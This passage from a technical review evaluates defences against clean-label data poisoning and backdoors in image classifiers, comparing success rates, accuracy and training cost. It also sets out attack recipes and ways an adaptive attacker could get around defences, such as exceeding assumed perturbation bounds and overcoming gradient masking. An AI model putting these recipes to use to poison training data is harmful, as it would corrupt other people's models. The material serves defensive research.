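where g(θ_k) is the gradient of the victim's batch at step k. For an attack to succeed, this sum has to become large and positive. At some stage the training gradients must therefore have pointed the same way as g_t, however the attacker made the poisons. Gradient matching aims directly at something that the other recipes have to achieve indirectly.

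For collision attacks in the transfer setting the connection is exact. Only the last layer is trained, and its gradient on an image x labelled "frog" is

$$\big(q(x)-e_{\text{frog}}\big)\,f(x)^{\top}$$

Here q(x) is the list of probabilities the network predicts, and e_frog is a list with 1 for "frog" and 0 elsewhere. If an attacker makes a poison's features coincide with the target's, so that f(p) = f(t), the network predicts the same probabilities for both images. The poison's gradient is then identical to that of the target labelled "frog", so a perfect collision is also a perfect gradient match. A gradient match doesn't require a collision, because several images that lie away from the target can have gradients that add up to the right one. Training against gradient matching therefore also trains the network against collisions, provided the five-step search comes close enough to finding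 them.

MetaPoison is a near relative as well. After one simulated step of size α, the loss its attacker wants to lower is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0)-\alpha\,\langle g_t,\,g_{\text{train}}\rangle$$

so the attacker is increasing the same inner product that gradient matching uses, without dividing by the lengths of the gradients.

If this explanation is right, protection should extend to any recipe that makes similar small changes to similar images, whether or not it is weaker than gradient matching. The explanation gives no reason to expect protection against poisons that look different from those the defender's search produces.

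### The overfitting objection

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, object that the method "could overfit a specific poisoning attack" and leave the network vulnerable to others. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes poisoning defences in general as mostly attack-specific and effective only against known methods.

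Hong and colleagues did not test the objection that simulated-poison training overfits to the recipe it simulates. They list simulated-poison training among the defences they compare with their own, but their experiment uses ordinary adversarial training instead, with seven attack steps and a bound of 4. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 96% of the time against ordinary adversarial training, which does not simulate any poisoning recipe and so cannot overfit to one. The result therefore has no bearing on the objection, though the list of defences could easily lead a reader to take it as a failure of simulated-poison training.

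The figures are hard to generalise from, even as evidence about ordinary adversarial training. Gradient matching succeeded only 2% of the time in the same experiment, but the network's clean accuracy was 66.5%. When Liu and colleagues tested ordinary adversarial training, their network kept 92.0% accuracy and the attack succeeded 60% of the time.

The results of Geiping and colleagues count against the simplest form of the objection. In the transfer setting, Bullseye Polytope always succeeded against an undefended network, but it failed in all 20 attempts against the defended one. A network that had learned to resist only gradient matching should have remained vulnerable to it.

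A narrower version of the objection still holds, because the defence seems to overfit to the kind of change the attacker makes more than to the attacker's algorithm. All the attacks in the table make faint changes to many pixels of ordinary photographs, apart from a slight colour shift in MetaPoison, and their objectives are closely related. They had also all been published before the defence, so its designers knew them. With visible triggers, training on noise patches barely protected the network against a logo.

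The strongest attack known in 2021 was far from the strongest possible. In Sleeper Agent, Souri and colleagues raised the success rate of a gradient-matching backdoor from 34% to 85% by selecting which images to poison and retraining the stand-in network, while keeping the same bound and matching objective.

Hong and colleagues found a wide gap between the perturbations they could guarantee protection against and those that existing attacks succeeded with. They conclude that either their guarantee is too cautious or current attacks use only part of what the bound allows. If the second explanation is right, a defender who simulates current attacks is preparing for weaker poisons than a future attacker could make.

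### Recipes published since 2021

No published study appears to have tested simulated-poison training against any recipe newer than the defence. Newer recipes include Sleeper Agent, from later in 2021, and several attacks that differ more from the simulated ones.

Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, is one of them. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's training set. They train a stand-in model on a public dataset plus images of the class they want the victim to output, then search for a single faint, image-wide pattern that pushes any image strongly towards that class. They add the pattern to training images that already belong to the class, and later to any input they want misclassified.

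Effective gradient-matching poisons are at local maxima of the loss on their own label, whereas the Narcissus pattern should lower that loss because it makes an image look more like its label to the network. Training on high-loss perturbations may therefore not help against it. The surrogate targets would also need a faint pattern across the whole image, but the published versions of the defence leave them unaltered or add a patch.

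Wicked Oddities uses an existing trigger but selects better images to poison, since some contribute much more to a backdoor than others. Its variants use the BadNets patch or one of two patterns that cover the whole picture. Simulated-poison training picks its poisons at random, so it does not reproduce this selection.

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned. Without a defence, Narcissus succeeded on 91% of triggered images and the three variants of Wicked Oddities on 90% to 94%. They compared several methods that find and remove poisons, but did not test simulated-poison training.

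Those results show why success against one recipe is a poor guide to success against another. Activation Clustering, which removes images that produce unusual activity in the network's last layer, cut the success rate of Narcissus to 4% but left all three variants of Wicked Oddities at 89% or more. Its protection failed to carry over even though it does not train on any recipe, and so did not overfit to one in the way the objection describes.

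*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) leaves the same gap. It describes a method that cleans images before training and tests it against the gradient matching, Narcissus and Bullseye Polytope attacks, but compares it with other cleaning methods, such as JPEG compression.

Poisons built from generated images would make a particularly informative test. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) starts from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step the attacker steers the picture towards the class they want and, more weakly, towards having a gradient that matches the target's. This might produce a convincing picture of a frog that is already close to being a good poison. The attacker then adds the usual perturbation of up to 16 and keeps only the images with the lowest matching loss.

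With 50 such images, 0.1% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in seven of ten trials, while ordinary gradient matching succeeded in two. Before the attacker added the final perturbation, people sorted 96.8% of the generated images into the correct class, compared with 93% of real CIFAR-10 pictures. A human inspector would therefore be unlikely to notice wrong labels.

This attack uses the objective the defender already simulates, but it starts from new images. Yang and colleagues argued that only some photographs have a sharp region of the loss close enough for an attacker to reach. The generator can supply images that have one within reach. In a training set with 50 of these images, nearly all the defender's simulated poisons would still start from ordinary photographs, and the bound of 16 would keep them close to those photographs. If the defence still stopped the attack, that would be good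 evidence that the network had learned to resist misleading gradients in general. The attack has so far been tested only against other defences, including mixup, against which it still succeeded in four trials out of ten.

### Attacks that lower overall accuracy

Geiping and colleagues limit their threat model to integrity attacks, which aim to cause particular mistakes in a network that otherwise works. They exclude availability attacks, which aim to make the network bad at its whole task. Someone might use an availability attack to make a collection of images useless as training data.

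Simulated-poison training does not suit availability attacks, which aim for a high error rate on all future inputs. To simulate an attack, the defender needs a surrogate target and a wrong label for it, but an availability attack has no particular target. The method also relies on most of the surrogate targets being clean. An availability attack typically alters most or all of the training set, so the supposedly clean part of each batch would be poisoned too.

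The usual defense against availability attacks is ordinary adversarial training, a special case of the 2021 objective. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* presents an attack that entangles the features of the training images, making the data less useful to the victim with or without adversarial training. The attack challenges what the paper describes as general agreement among researchers that these poisons do little harm if the defender trains with a perturbation bound at least as large as the attacker's.

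## What if the attacker knows the defence or can poison more data?

An attacker who knows about a defence can design poisons to get around it. Suppose a developer filters out every training image whose features look unusual for its class. In a test, this filter may catch every poison made with an existing recipe. But an attacker who knows about the filter can look for poisons with ordinary features, which the test didn't cover.

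Researchers therefore try to test defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks modified in response to the defence. Geiping and colleagues note that researchers follow this practice more strictly for test-time attacks than for poisoning. Yang and colleagues, for instance, discuss adaptive attacks on their own method but leave the experiments to future work.

### Training the stand-in with the defence

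In most of Geiping and colleagues' standard-budget tests, the attacker adapted by crafting poisons on a network trained with the same defence and settings as the victim's. This gives the attacker a better estimate of the target's gradient (for gradient matching) or its features (for collision attacks). The attack is otherwise unchanged.

The workshop paper calls this the "optimal" way to attack the defence, which can only mean the best of the methods tried. It assumes the attacker knows the split probability and the perturbation bound, which a real attacker would have to guess. However, each attack began from a single random start instead of the original eight. One start was usually enough against undefended networks, but extra starts may matter more when good poisons are harder to find.

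This attacker also ignores the second perturbation that the defender usually adds to a real poison before training on it.

### Putting the defence inside the attack

Geiping and colleagues also tried an attack that accounts for the second perturbation. While crafting the poisons, they ran the defender's simulated attack on them to optimise the images the victim actually trains on. This made the attack weaker. They attribute the failure to gradient masking, which *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines as a defence making gradients less useful to an attacker, intentionally or not. The attacker's search follows gradients, so it stalls even though effective attacks may still exist.

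Their explanation goes no further, but the structure of the defence suggests two causes. Let z be a poison as the attacker publishes it, and δ(z, ξ) the perturbation the defender adds, where ξ stands for the random choices in that batch. The attacker wants a low matching loss 𝓑 after the defender's change, and has to work out how each pixel of z affects it:

$$\nabla_z\,\mathcal{B}\big(z+\delta(z,\xi)\big)=\Big(I+\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial z}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla\mathcal{B}(z+\delta)$$

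Here I is the identity matrix. The first problem is that ξ changes at every step, so the gradient keeps changing direction. The second is the term ∂δ/∂z, which describes how the defender's perturbation changes with the poison. The defender moves each pixel up or down by a fixed amount, so a tiny change in z usually leaves δ unchanged, and the computed derivative is zero. A slightly larger change in z could reverse many of those moves, but the gradient does not capture this effect.

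Randomness alone doesn't necessarily ruin an attack, since gradient matching became much stronger when it simulated the victim's random flips and crops. But a flip doesn't depend on the poison, and its derivative is exact. An attacker might overcome the masking by averaging over many random draws at each step and replacing the defender's up-or-down moves with a smooth approximation. Geiping and colleagues do not report trying either method.

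### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Defences against test-time attacks have a poor record against attackers who know the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed to deal with the masking broke six of those completely and the other partially. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that a slight change to an existing attack is sometimes enough, and that when an attack fails, the right one may not have been found yet.

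The masking that Geiping and colleagues encountered is less damaging than in those cases because it arose in a step of the attacker's own calculation that the attacker could leave out. The main experiments left it out, so their results stand. But the one attack that accounted for everything the defender does never worked properly, so its failure doesn't show whether some poisons could survive the second perturbation.

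The defended network itself might also mask gradients. Gradient matching depends on a second derivative, and if training makes that derivative tiny or erratic around the training images, the search could miss effective poisons. Researchers who study test-time attacks have several checks for gradient masking. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for example, checks that multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, that attacks made on the model beat attacks transferred from another model, and that accuracy falls to zero once the perturbations are large enough.

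The second of these checks can be adapted to poisoning. Poisons crafted on a defended stand-in should work better against a defended victim than poisons crafted on an ordinary network. If they work worse, something is probably interfering with the search. This comparison is uninformative for gradient matching at s = 0.75, because both kinds of poison failed every time. It would be more useful at s = 0.25, where some gradient-matching attacks still succeed.

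Passing such checks would not be conclusive either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a counterexample to the common practice of treating five such signs as a conclusive test.

### Larger poison budgets

Geiping and colleagues also raised the poison budget in stages from the standard 1% to 10%. That is 5,000 images, the entire class from which the attacker draws the poisons. The attack's success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. For P poisons, that means approximately

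$$\text{success}(P)\approx a+b\,\log_{10}\frac{P}{500}$$

where a is the success rate at the standard budget and b is the amount gained by poisoning ten times as many images. Every doubling adds the same number of percentage points, about 0.3b. Going from 500 poisons to 1,000 therefore helps the attacker as much as going from 2,500 to 5,000.

This is fairly good news for the defender, because protection weakens gradually within the tested range, without a sudden collapse. But a perfect score at 1% does not carry over to larger budgets. The rise also suggests that the attack's search was at least partly working, because adding poisons should not have helped a completely broken search.

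The formula can't hold indefinitely, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The natural limit for this kind of attack on CIFAR-10 is poisoning 10% of the training data, because every poison must carry the label the attacker wants, and at 10% every image with that label has been altered. A batch of 128 then contains about 13 real poisons, still far fewer than the 96 or so that the defender simulates.

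Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that these percentages may not carry over to datasets of other sizes. An attacker is unlikely to control a tenth of a large collection of web images, but might control most of its pictures of one rare object.

### Perturbations beyond the assumed bound

Geiping and colleagues did not test the defence against faint perturbations that exceed its assumed bound. An attacker who knows the defender assumed ε = 16 could use 20 or 24, though a person looking at the images might notice. Geiping and colleagues note that an attacker can beat ordinary adversarial training when its bound is smaller than the attacker's.

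An attacker could also keep the overall change similar but spread it differently across the pixels. Hong and colleagues tested this against their own defence, which adds random noise to each training image and then removes it with a diffusion model. They ran gradient matching once with the usual limit on each pixel and once with a limit on the total size of the change, which allows larger changes to a few pixels. The lowest noise setting cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 9% with the per-pixel limit, but only from 71% to 54% with the total-size limit. Sleeper Agent's success rate with the total-size limit even rose, from 40.5% to 66.5%. Simulated-poison training limits each pixel separately, so poisons made with a total-size limit would be a good test of it.

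### When ordinary adversarial training met poisons designed for it

Attacks that lower a network's overall accuracy fall outside what simulated-poison training covers, but they provide a useful precedent. A short argument supports the earlier consensus that ordinary adversarial training neutralises them when the defender's bound is large enough. Suppose the attacker changes a clean image x to x + Δ, within the defender's bound ε. Among the perturbations the defender searches is −Δ, which restores the clean image, so

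$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,x,y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,x+\Delta+\delta,\,y)$$

If training makes the right-hand side small, the loss on the clean image must be small too.

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) designed poisons that give images of different classes overlapping features. This plausibly makes it hard for training to reach a low worst-case loss. The inequality still holds, but it guarantees little when that loss is high.

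The code published by Wen and colleagues shows that, to make the poisons, the attacker first trains a robust reference network on clean data. The attacker then calculates the average features of each class. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions of the next step, in which the attacker perturbs each image either to push its features away from the average of its own class or to pull them towards the average of the nearest other class.

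When attacker and defender both had a bound of 8, these poisons lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 13.31%. That was seven times the drop from earlier poisons, and equivalent to discarding 83% of the training data. Wen and colleagues report that the attack also worked against defenders with larger bounds, on partly poisoned datasets and against defences adapted to it.

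The network remained usable, so the defence did not fail outright. But the earlier agreement was based on attacks that nobody had designed against robust networks. Wen and colleagues trained the reference network robustly and also gave the attacker a new objective. Geiping and colleagues' adaptive attacker similarly trains its stand-in network with the defence, simulated-poison training, but keeps the old objective.

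Measuring only accuracy on clean test images can also miss a weakness. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2022) note that earlier work on adversarial training with manipulated data mostly did this. They found that manipulated data can leave that accuracy high while removing the resistance to test-time attacks that the training was meant to provide.

### Are current attacks too weak to be a good test?

Hong and colleagues' diffusion defence guarantees that if the attacker's changes to the training data stay within a certain size, the prediction for a given test image will, with high probability, stay the same. When researchers use the same technique against test-time attacks, real attacks bring accuracy close to the guaranteed minimum. For example, if the guarantee is 50% accuracy, an attacker might bring the network down to 55%.

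Existing clean-label attacks fail even at perturbation sizes for which Hong and colleagues cannot guarantee protection. In the transfer setting, Bullseye Polytope with a bound of 16 always succeeded against an undefended network but never against one defended at the lowest noise setting, which reduced clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. The attacks may fail because they use only part of the perturbation the bound permits. If so, the same weakness may partly explain the failures against simulated-poison training, which was tested on mostly the same attacks.

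The other explanation, an overcautious guarantee, is hard to rule out because of how Hong and colleagues define the guarantee. They measure the distance between two training sets by adding up the changes to all the images. By their conversion, one image with every pixel changed by 16 contributes 3.48, so 500 such poisons could add up to 1,740, while the guarantee in their main transfer result covers a distance of 0.1. Attacks may fail well outside that radius because training tolerates far larger changes than the method can prove safe.

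Hong and colleagues' results with the total-size limit also show that some existing attacks get past mild denoising. Their strongest attackers knew the victim's architecture and weights, but Hong and colleagues do not describe crafting any poisons to survive the denoising. Since the attacks were weak against a defence they had not been adapted to, the results support developing better adaptive attacks more than they support any particular defence.

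### What a convincing adaptive test would include

The attacker should start with a stand-in network trained with the same defence and settings, as Geiping and colleagues already provided, then use several such networks and retrain them on the unfinished poisons as Sleeper Agent does. The attacker should increase the number of random starts and crafting steps until further increases no longer help. The attacker also needs an objective that accounts for the second perturbation, and should use averaging and smooth approximations to deal with the masking. Poisons transferred from undefended networks and a gradient-free search would help reveal any remaining masking.

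It makes sense to start with a weak version of the defence, such as s = 0.25, and confirm that the adapted attack beats the unadapted one there before moving to 0.75. The experimenters should then raise the budget and the perturbation bound, even beyond the ε the defender assumed, until the attack succeeds, because an attack that fails at every strength may just be broken. They should also count any misclassification of the target as a success, since an attacker may be content with any wrong label.

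There should be more targets, and all of them should be new. It would take about 60 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the true success rate down to 5%.

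## What does it cost, and do cheaper defences do as well?

Simulating poisons makes training a network roughly ten times slower. Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one consumer GPU in 16 minutes without the defence and 4 hours 14 minutes with it, 16 times as long. On a data-centre GPU, Yang and colleagues needed 15 minutes without the defence and 2 hours 26 minutes with it, ten times as long. Their training time on TinyImageNet rose from one hour to seven, even at the milder setting of s = 0.5. At these ratios, a week-long training run would take seven to sixteen weeks. The finished network runs as fast as an undefended one, so the extra time is needed only once, during training.

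### Where the time goes

In a 40-pass run, the defender updates the weights about 15,600 times and takes five attack steps before each update, or about 78,000 in total. With gradient matching, each attack step takes longer than a normal update because it requires a second derivative.

A rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the slowdown: computing derivatives backwards through a network takes about twice as long as running the network forwards. If a forward run on the whole batch takes one unit of time, a normal update takes three. In an attack step, the defender first computes the poisons' gradient g_p, which takes 3s units because poisons make up a share s of the batch. Differentiating that whole calculation with respect to the pixels takes about twice as long again, or 6s units. The defender also computes the targets' gradient g_t once per batch, in 3(1 − s) units. With K attack steps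 per batch, training therefore takes

$$\frac{3+3(1-s)+9sK}{3}=1+(1-s)+3sK$$

times as long as normal. For s = 0.75 and K = 5 this gives 12.5, which lies between the two measured ratios. The estimate does not come from the papers, and it captures the effect of s only loosely. At s = 0.25 it gives 5.5, while Yang and colleagues measured 7.5.

The attack steps account for 11.25 of the 12.5, so taking one step instead of five would reduce the total to 3.5. Geiping and colleagues chose five as a compromise between a strong simulated attack and a short training time.

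Training time also depends on which attack the defender simulates. Collision attacks such as Bullseye Polytope are faster to simulate because they need no second derivative. In the fine-tuning setting, training took 17 minutes without a defence, an hour when the defender simulated Bullseye Polytope, and 4 hours 20 minutes when the defender simulated gradient matching. The gradient matching version is slower, but it is the one whose protection carried over to other attacks.

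The factor of 16 is less certain than it looks, because Geiping and colleagues ran their experiments on a mixture of machines. In their MetaPoison test, simulating gradient matching took 70 minutes, compared with 28 for the undefended network, a factor of only 2.5. The difference in hardware may explain much of the gap between the two factors.

The running time also helps explain why the experiments are so small. Each from-scratch trial took about eight GPU-hours because the attacker had to train a defended stand-in network too, so measuring one success rate over 20 trials took 160 GPU-hours. At the speed Yang and colleagues measured, a 200-pass run would take about 12 hours per network. Repeating their test on 100 poisoned datasets with runs of that length would take one GPU 50 days.

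### How much accuracy it costs

Each cell below gives clean accuracy, followed by training time where the source reports it.

| Setting | Source | Undefended | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch, 40 passes | Geiping and colleagues | 92.0%, 16 min | – | – | 88.3%, 4 h 14 min |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch, 40 passes | Yang and colleagues | 92.5%, 15 min | 91.5%, 1 h 53 min | 90.7%, 2 h 2 min | 88.0%, 2 h 26 min |
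| CIFAR-10, from scratch, 80 passes | Liu and colleagues | 93.5% | 93.3%, 2 h 39 min | 92.8%, 3 h 41 min | 91.3%, 4 h 30 min |
| CIFAR-10, transfer | Geiping and colleagues | 92.0%, 8 min | 91.2%, 31 min | 89.8%, 35 min | 88.6%, 40 min |
| TinyImageNet, from scratch | Yang and colleagues | 61.8%, 1 h | – | 53.5%, 7 h | – |

When accuracy falls from 92.0% to 88.3%, the network makes 46% more mistakes on ordinary images. Many developers would not accept that to prevent an attack that may never happen.

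Training for longer may recover some of the accuracy. At s = 0.75, accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points after 40 passes in one outside test and by 2.2 points after 80 passes in the other. A network that rarely sees the same version of an image twice could plausibly need more passes to learn it. But the two tests also used different learning-rate schedules, so the number of passes may not be the only cause of the difference. Longer training would also take even more computing time.

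The TinyImageNet result is more worrying because the defence lowered accuracy by 8.3 points at s = 0.5, compared with 1.8 points or less in the two from-scratch tests on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and is much harder, so it is a better guide to realistic tasks, but this is a single comparison. Nobody appears to have reported the drop in accuracy on TinyImageNet at s = 0.75, the setting that gave the best protection on CIFAR-10.

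Accuracy also fell more when the defender trained without random flips and crops, as in the MetaPoison experiment. It dropped from 86.1% to 81.3% when the defender simulated MetaPoison, and to 78.4% with gradient matching.

### Noisy gradients and ordinary adversarial training

The table compares defences against gradient matching on networks trained from scratch. Each cell gives the attack success rate, clean accuracy and training time, in that order. Yang and colleagues used fainter poisons (ε = 8) and 40 passes, while Liu and colleagues used ε = 16 and 80 passes, so figures are directly comparable only within a column.

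| Defence | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25%, 92.5%, 15 min | 75%, 93.5%, no time given |
| Simulated-poison training, s = 0.5 | 1%, 90.7%, 2 h 2 min | 10%, 92.8%, 3 h 41 min |
| Simulated-poison training, s = 0.75 | 0%, 88.0%, 2 h 26 min | 0%, 91.3%, 4 h 30 min |
| Ordinary adversarial training | – | 60%, 92.0%, 2 h 37 min |
| Differentially private training | 2%, 70.3%, 16 min | 5%, 75.7%, 38 min |
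| Deep k-NN (filter) | 21%, 91.9%, 2 h 25 min | 75%, 93.7%, 2 h 55 min |
| Spectral signatures (filter) | 17%, 90.1%, 40 min | – |
| Activation Clustering (filter) | 9%, 84.2%, 31 min | 45%, 87.7%, 1 h 1 min |
| EPIC, mild setting | 2.7%, 90.9%, 22 min | 0%, 90.0%, 48 min |
| EPIC, stricter setting | 1.3%, 89.0%, 19 min | – |
| FrieNDs | – | 0%, 91.5%, 37 min |

Differentially private training (DP-SGD), which clips gradients and adds noise to them, stops most attacks and takes hardly any extra time, but it lowers accuracy by about 20 points. Training for 200 passes raised the defended network's accuracy to 80.7%, compared with 95.0% for an undefended network.

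Results for this method in the transfer setting conflict. Geiping and colleagues found that Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time at the highest noise level, where accuracy was only 69.8%. Hong and colleagues measured 7% success at 93.9% accuracy. One possible reason is that Geiping and colleagues limited the gradient of the whole batch, whereas standard differentially private training limits each image's gradient separately, which limits each poison's influence more directly.

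Simulated-poison training improves on ordinary adversarial training. In the transfer setting, both took about 40 minutes and stopped at least 18 of 20 Bullseye attacks, but simulated-poison training kept 88.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for ordinary adversarial training with a bound of 8. When networks were trained from scratch, Liu and colleagues' version of ordinary adversarial training preserved accuracy but let most attacks through. They do not state its bound, but the high accuracy suggests it was small.

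### Removing suspicious images

The Deep k-NN filter flags images whose label disagrees with the labels of their nearest neighbours in feature space. Spectral signatures removes the images that lie furthest out along the main direction in which a class's features vary. Activation Clustering splits each class into two groups by their last-layer features and discards the smaller group. With these methods, the defender usually has to train a network, filter the data and then train again.

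Filters did badly in the from-scratch comparison, where the poisons do not need to gather around the target. Against Bullseye Polytope in the transfer setting they did very well:

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 min |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 min |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 min |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% | 3 h 29 min |
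| Simulated-poison training, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.6% | 40 min |

Geiping and colleagues say their defence matches the filters here, which is fair for attack success, since two successes in 20 could differ from none by chance. But the two better filters kept about three points more accuracy and took less than a quarter of the time. When the defence simulates gradient matching instead of Bullseye Polytope, no attacks succeed and accuracy is 90.3%, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

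This setting suits filters because 500 poisons packed around one image are easy to spot. The defenders using Deep k-NN and Spectral signatures also knew exactly how many poisons to look for, but Activation Clustering stopped every attack without that number. A developer who retrains only the last layer therefore has good reason to try a filter first, unless the attacker is likely to know about the filter and design poisons with ordinary-looking features.

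Yang and colleagues designed their own method, EPIC, to remove poisons while the network trains. The defender trains normally for at least ten passes, then computes a gradient g_i for every image. Within each class, the defender looks for a set S of representative images that minimises

$$\sum_i\;\min_{j\in S}\;\|g_i-g_j\|_2$$

so that every image has a representative with a similar gradient. If a representative has no image to represent except itself, its gradient is unlike the others in its class, and the defender deletes it. The defender repeats this every few passes. The mild setting in the table picks 10% of the images as representatives, and the stricter one picks 20%.

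EPIC is fast because the defender only needs gradients at the input of the last layer and each deletion leaves fewer images to train on. Apart from speed, it does no better than simulated-poison training on CIFAR-10. At s = 0.5, simulated-poison training let 1% of attacks through at 90.7% accuracy, while the two EPIC settings let through 2.7% at 90.9% and 1.3% at 89.0%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that simulated-poison training offers equally good trade-offs but takes about six times as long. On TinyImageNet, EPIC did better overall. Both methods stopped all ten attacks, but EPIC kept 57.5% accuracy and took one hour instead of seven.

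Later tests were less favourable to EPIC. Han and colleagues found that when they trained from scratch against gradient matching, EPIC deleted an average of between 19,405 and 20,174 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, including only about 60 of the 500 poisons. Deleting 40% of the images at random would have removed about 200.

Yet gradient matching at ε = 16 succeeded only 5% of the time after this filtering, compared with 95% without a defence. The two results are compatible if EPIC deletes the few dozen poisons that contribute most to the attack, as Yang and colleagues intended, but Han and colleagues did not check which poisons it deleted. In their TinyImageNet test, EPIC deleted about 40,000 of 100,000 images, and Bullseye Polytope's success rate stayed at 30%.

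Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, deletes far fewer images. They first train a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, which teaches it to place similar pictures close together. The defender also needs a small set G of images that an expert has checked, by default 20 clean ones and two poisons. For each remaining training image i, the defender calculates a weighted vote:

$$p_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\,v_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

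The vote v_j is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, sim measures the similarity of two images' features, and τ controls how strongly the closest images dominate. The defender deletes any image whose p_i is at least 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average while deleting fewer than 1,000 images. Collision attacks then failed every time, and gradient matching succeeded at most 5% of the time. Training the feature extractor takes about 30 minutes, and scanning a dataset takes four minutes. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only half of the poisons but reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 30% to 10%.

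The main obstacle is finding the two confirmed poisons. A developer who has them already knows an attack is under way, whereas simulated-poison training doesn't require that knowledge. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poisons of this kind. They leave tests against attackers who know about SAGE to future work.

Their from-scratch accuracy figures are also odd. With Deep k-NN, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1% after the filter deleted about 225 images, less than half a percent of the data. Deleting so few images is unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the filtered and unfiltered networks probably differed in some other part of their training. That difference may also have weakened the attacks, which makes the low attack success rates for Deep k-NN and EPIC hard to interpret. This matters less for SAGE, which removed 96% of the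 poisons and should therefore stop most attacks anyway.

Another defence discards unusual gradients instead of images. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, developed RandEigen, a fast algorithm that does this at each update. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, randomly discards gradients that lie far out along it, and averages the rest. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it cut the success rate of gradient matching from 87.0% to 4.2%, while accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.1%.

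RandEigen is faster than earlier algorithms that offer similar guarantees, but it may not be faster than simulated-poison training. In a test where many participants trained one model together, RandEigen took about 2.4 seconds per update to average 100 gradients from a small network. At that speed, the 15,600 updates of a CIFAR-10 run would take more than ten hours, and a ResNet-18 has about 40 times as many weights as the network in that test.

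### Altering every image

A defender who cannot identify the poisons can alter all the training images slightly, in the hope of spoiling the attacker's precise perturbations. Liu and colleagues do this with FrieNDs, which adds two kinds of noise. After five passes of training, the defender looks for the largest change n_i to each image that barely affects the network's output:

$$n_i=\arg\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le 16}\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x_i+n)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|n\|_2$$

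The first term measures how far the predicted probabilities move, and λ sets how strongly the search favours larger noise. The defender computes this "friendly" noise once per image and adds it to the image for the rest of training, along with fresh random noise of up to 16 at each pass.

FrieNDs took 37 minutes, while simulated-poison training at s = 0.75 took four and a half hours, about seven times as long. The two defences did equally well in this test. Neither let any of the 20 attacks through, and although Liu and colleagues present their accuracy of 91.52% as an improvement on 91.29%, the difference is smaller than the standard error of 0.28 points.

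The reported 37 minutes covers one training run. Liu and colleagues also searched over four learning rates and two values of λ for the friendly noise. Repeating that search with full training runs would take about five hours and cancel out the time saved, but a developer who reused their settings could skip it.

The optimised "friendly" noise may not be necessary, since the same paper's results show no benefit from adding it to uniform random noise. Uniform noise of up to 32 also stopped every attack on its own, at 91.6% accuracy. Two other kinds of random noise lowered accuracy to about 89%, which is why Liu and colleagues recommend combining random noise with friendly noise.

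Simulated-poison training has a clearer advantage in the transfer setting. In Geiping and colleagues' test, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 35% of the time against FrieNDs and 10% of the time against simulated-poison training. FrieNDs also reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 79.4%, compared with 88.6% for simulated-poison training. However, Hong and colleagues later measured 10% success and 90.2% accuracy for FrieNDs against the same attack, so this advantage may depend on the setup.

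Hong and colleagues remove the attacker's changes with a diffusion model instead of covering them with noise. In the transfer setting, this gave better protection and higher accuracy than simulated-poison training, with no successful Bullseye attacks and 93.3% accuracy. When the network was trained from scratch, accuracy fell far more, from 92.3% to 86.5% at the lowest noise setting and to 71.9% at the next, where gradient matching still succeeded 3% of the time.

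Denoising takes little compute if a suitable diffusion model already exists, since the defender runs it once over the training data. The guarantee takes much more, because the defender has to train many networks on differently denoised copies of the data. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000, which took 1.7 GPU-days even at 15 seconds each.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) replaces each image with a simplified copy. An encoder turns the image into an 8-by-8 grid of vectors, the method swaps each vector for the closest of 512 standard ones, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the result. Small perturbations tend to disappear because they rarely change which standard vector is closest. A second network, trained to tell real images from rebuilt ones, pushes the decoder to keep the rebuilt images sharp.

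This defence cut gradient matching's success rate from 44% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.8%. Against Bullseye Polytope in the fine-tuning setting, it cut the success rate from 46% to 0%, and accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.4%. FrieNDs also stopped gradient matching in this comparison, with 91.2% accuracy, but 8% of Bullseye Polytope attacks still succeeded.

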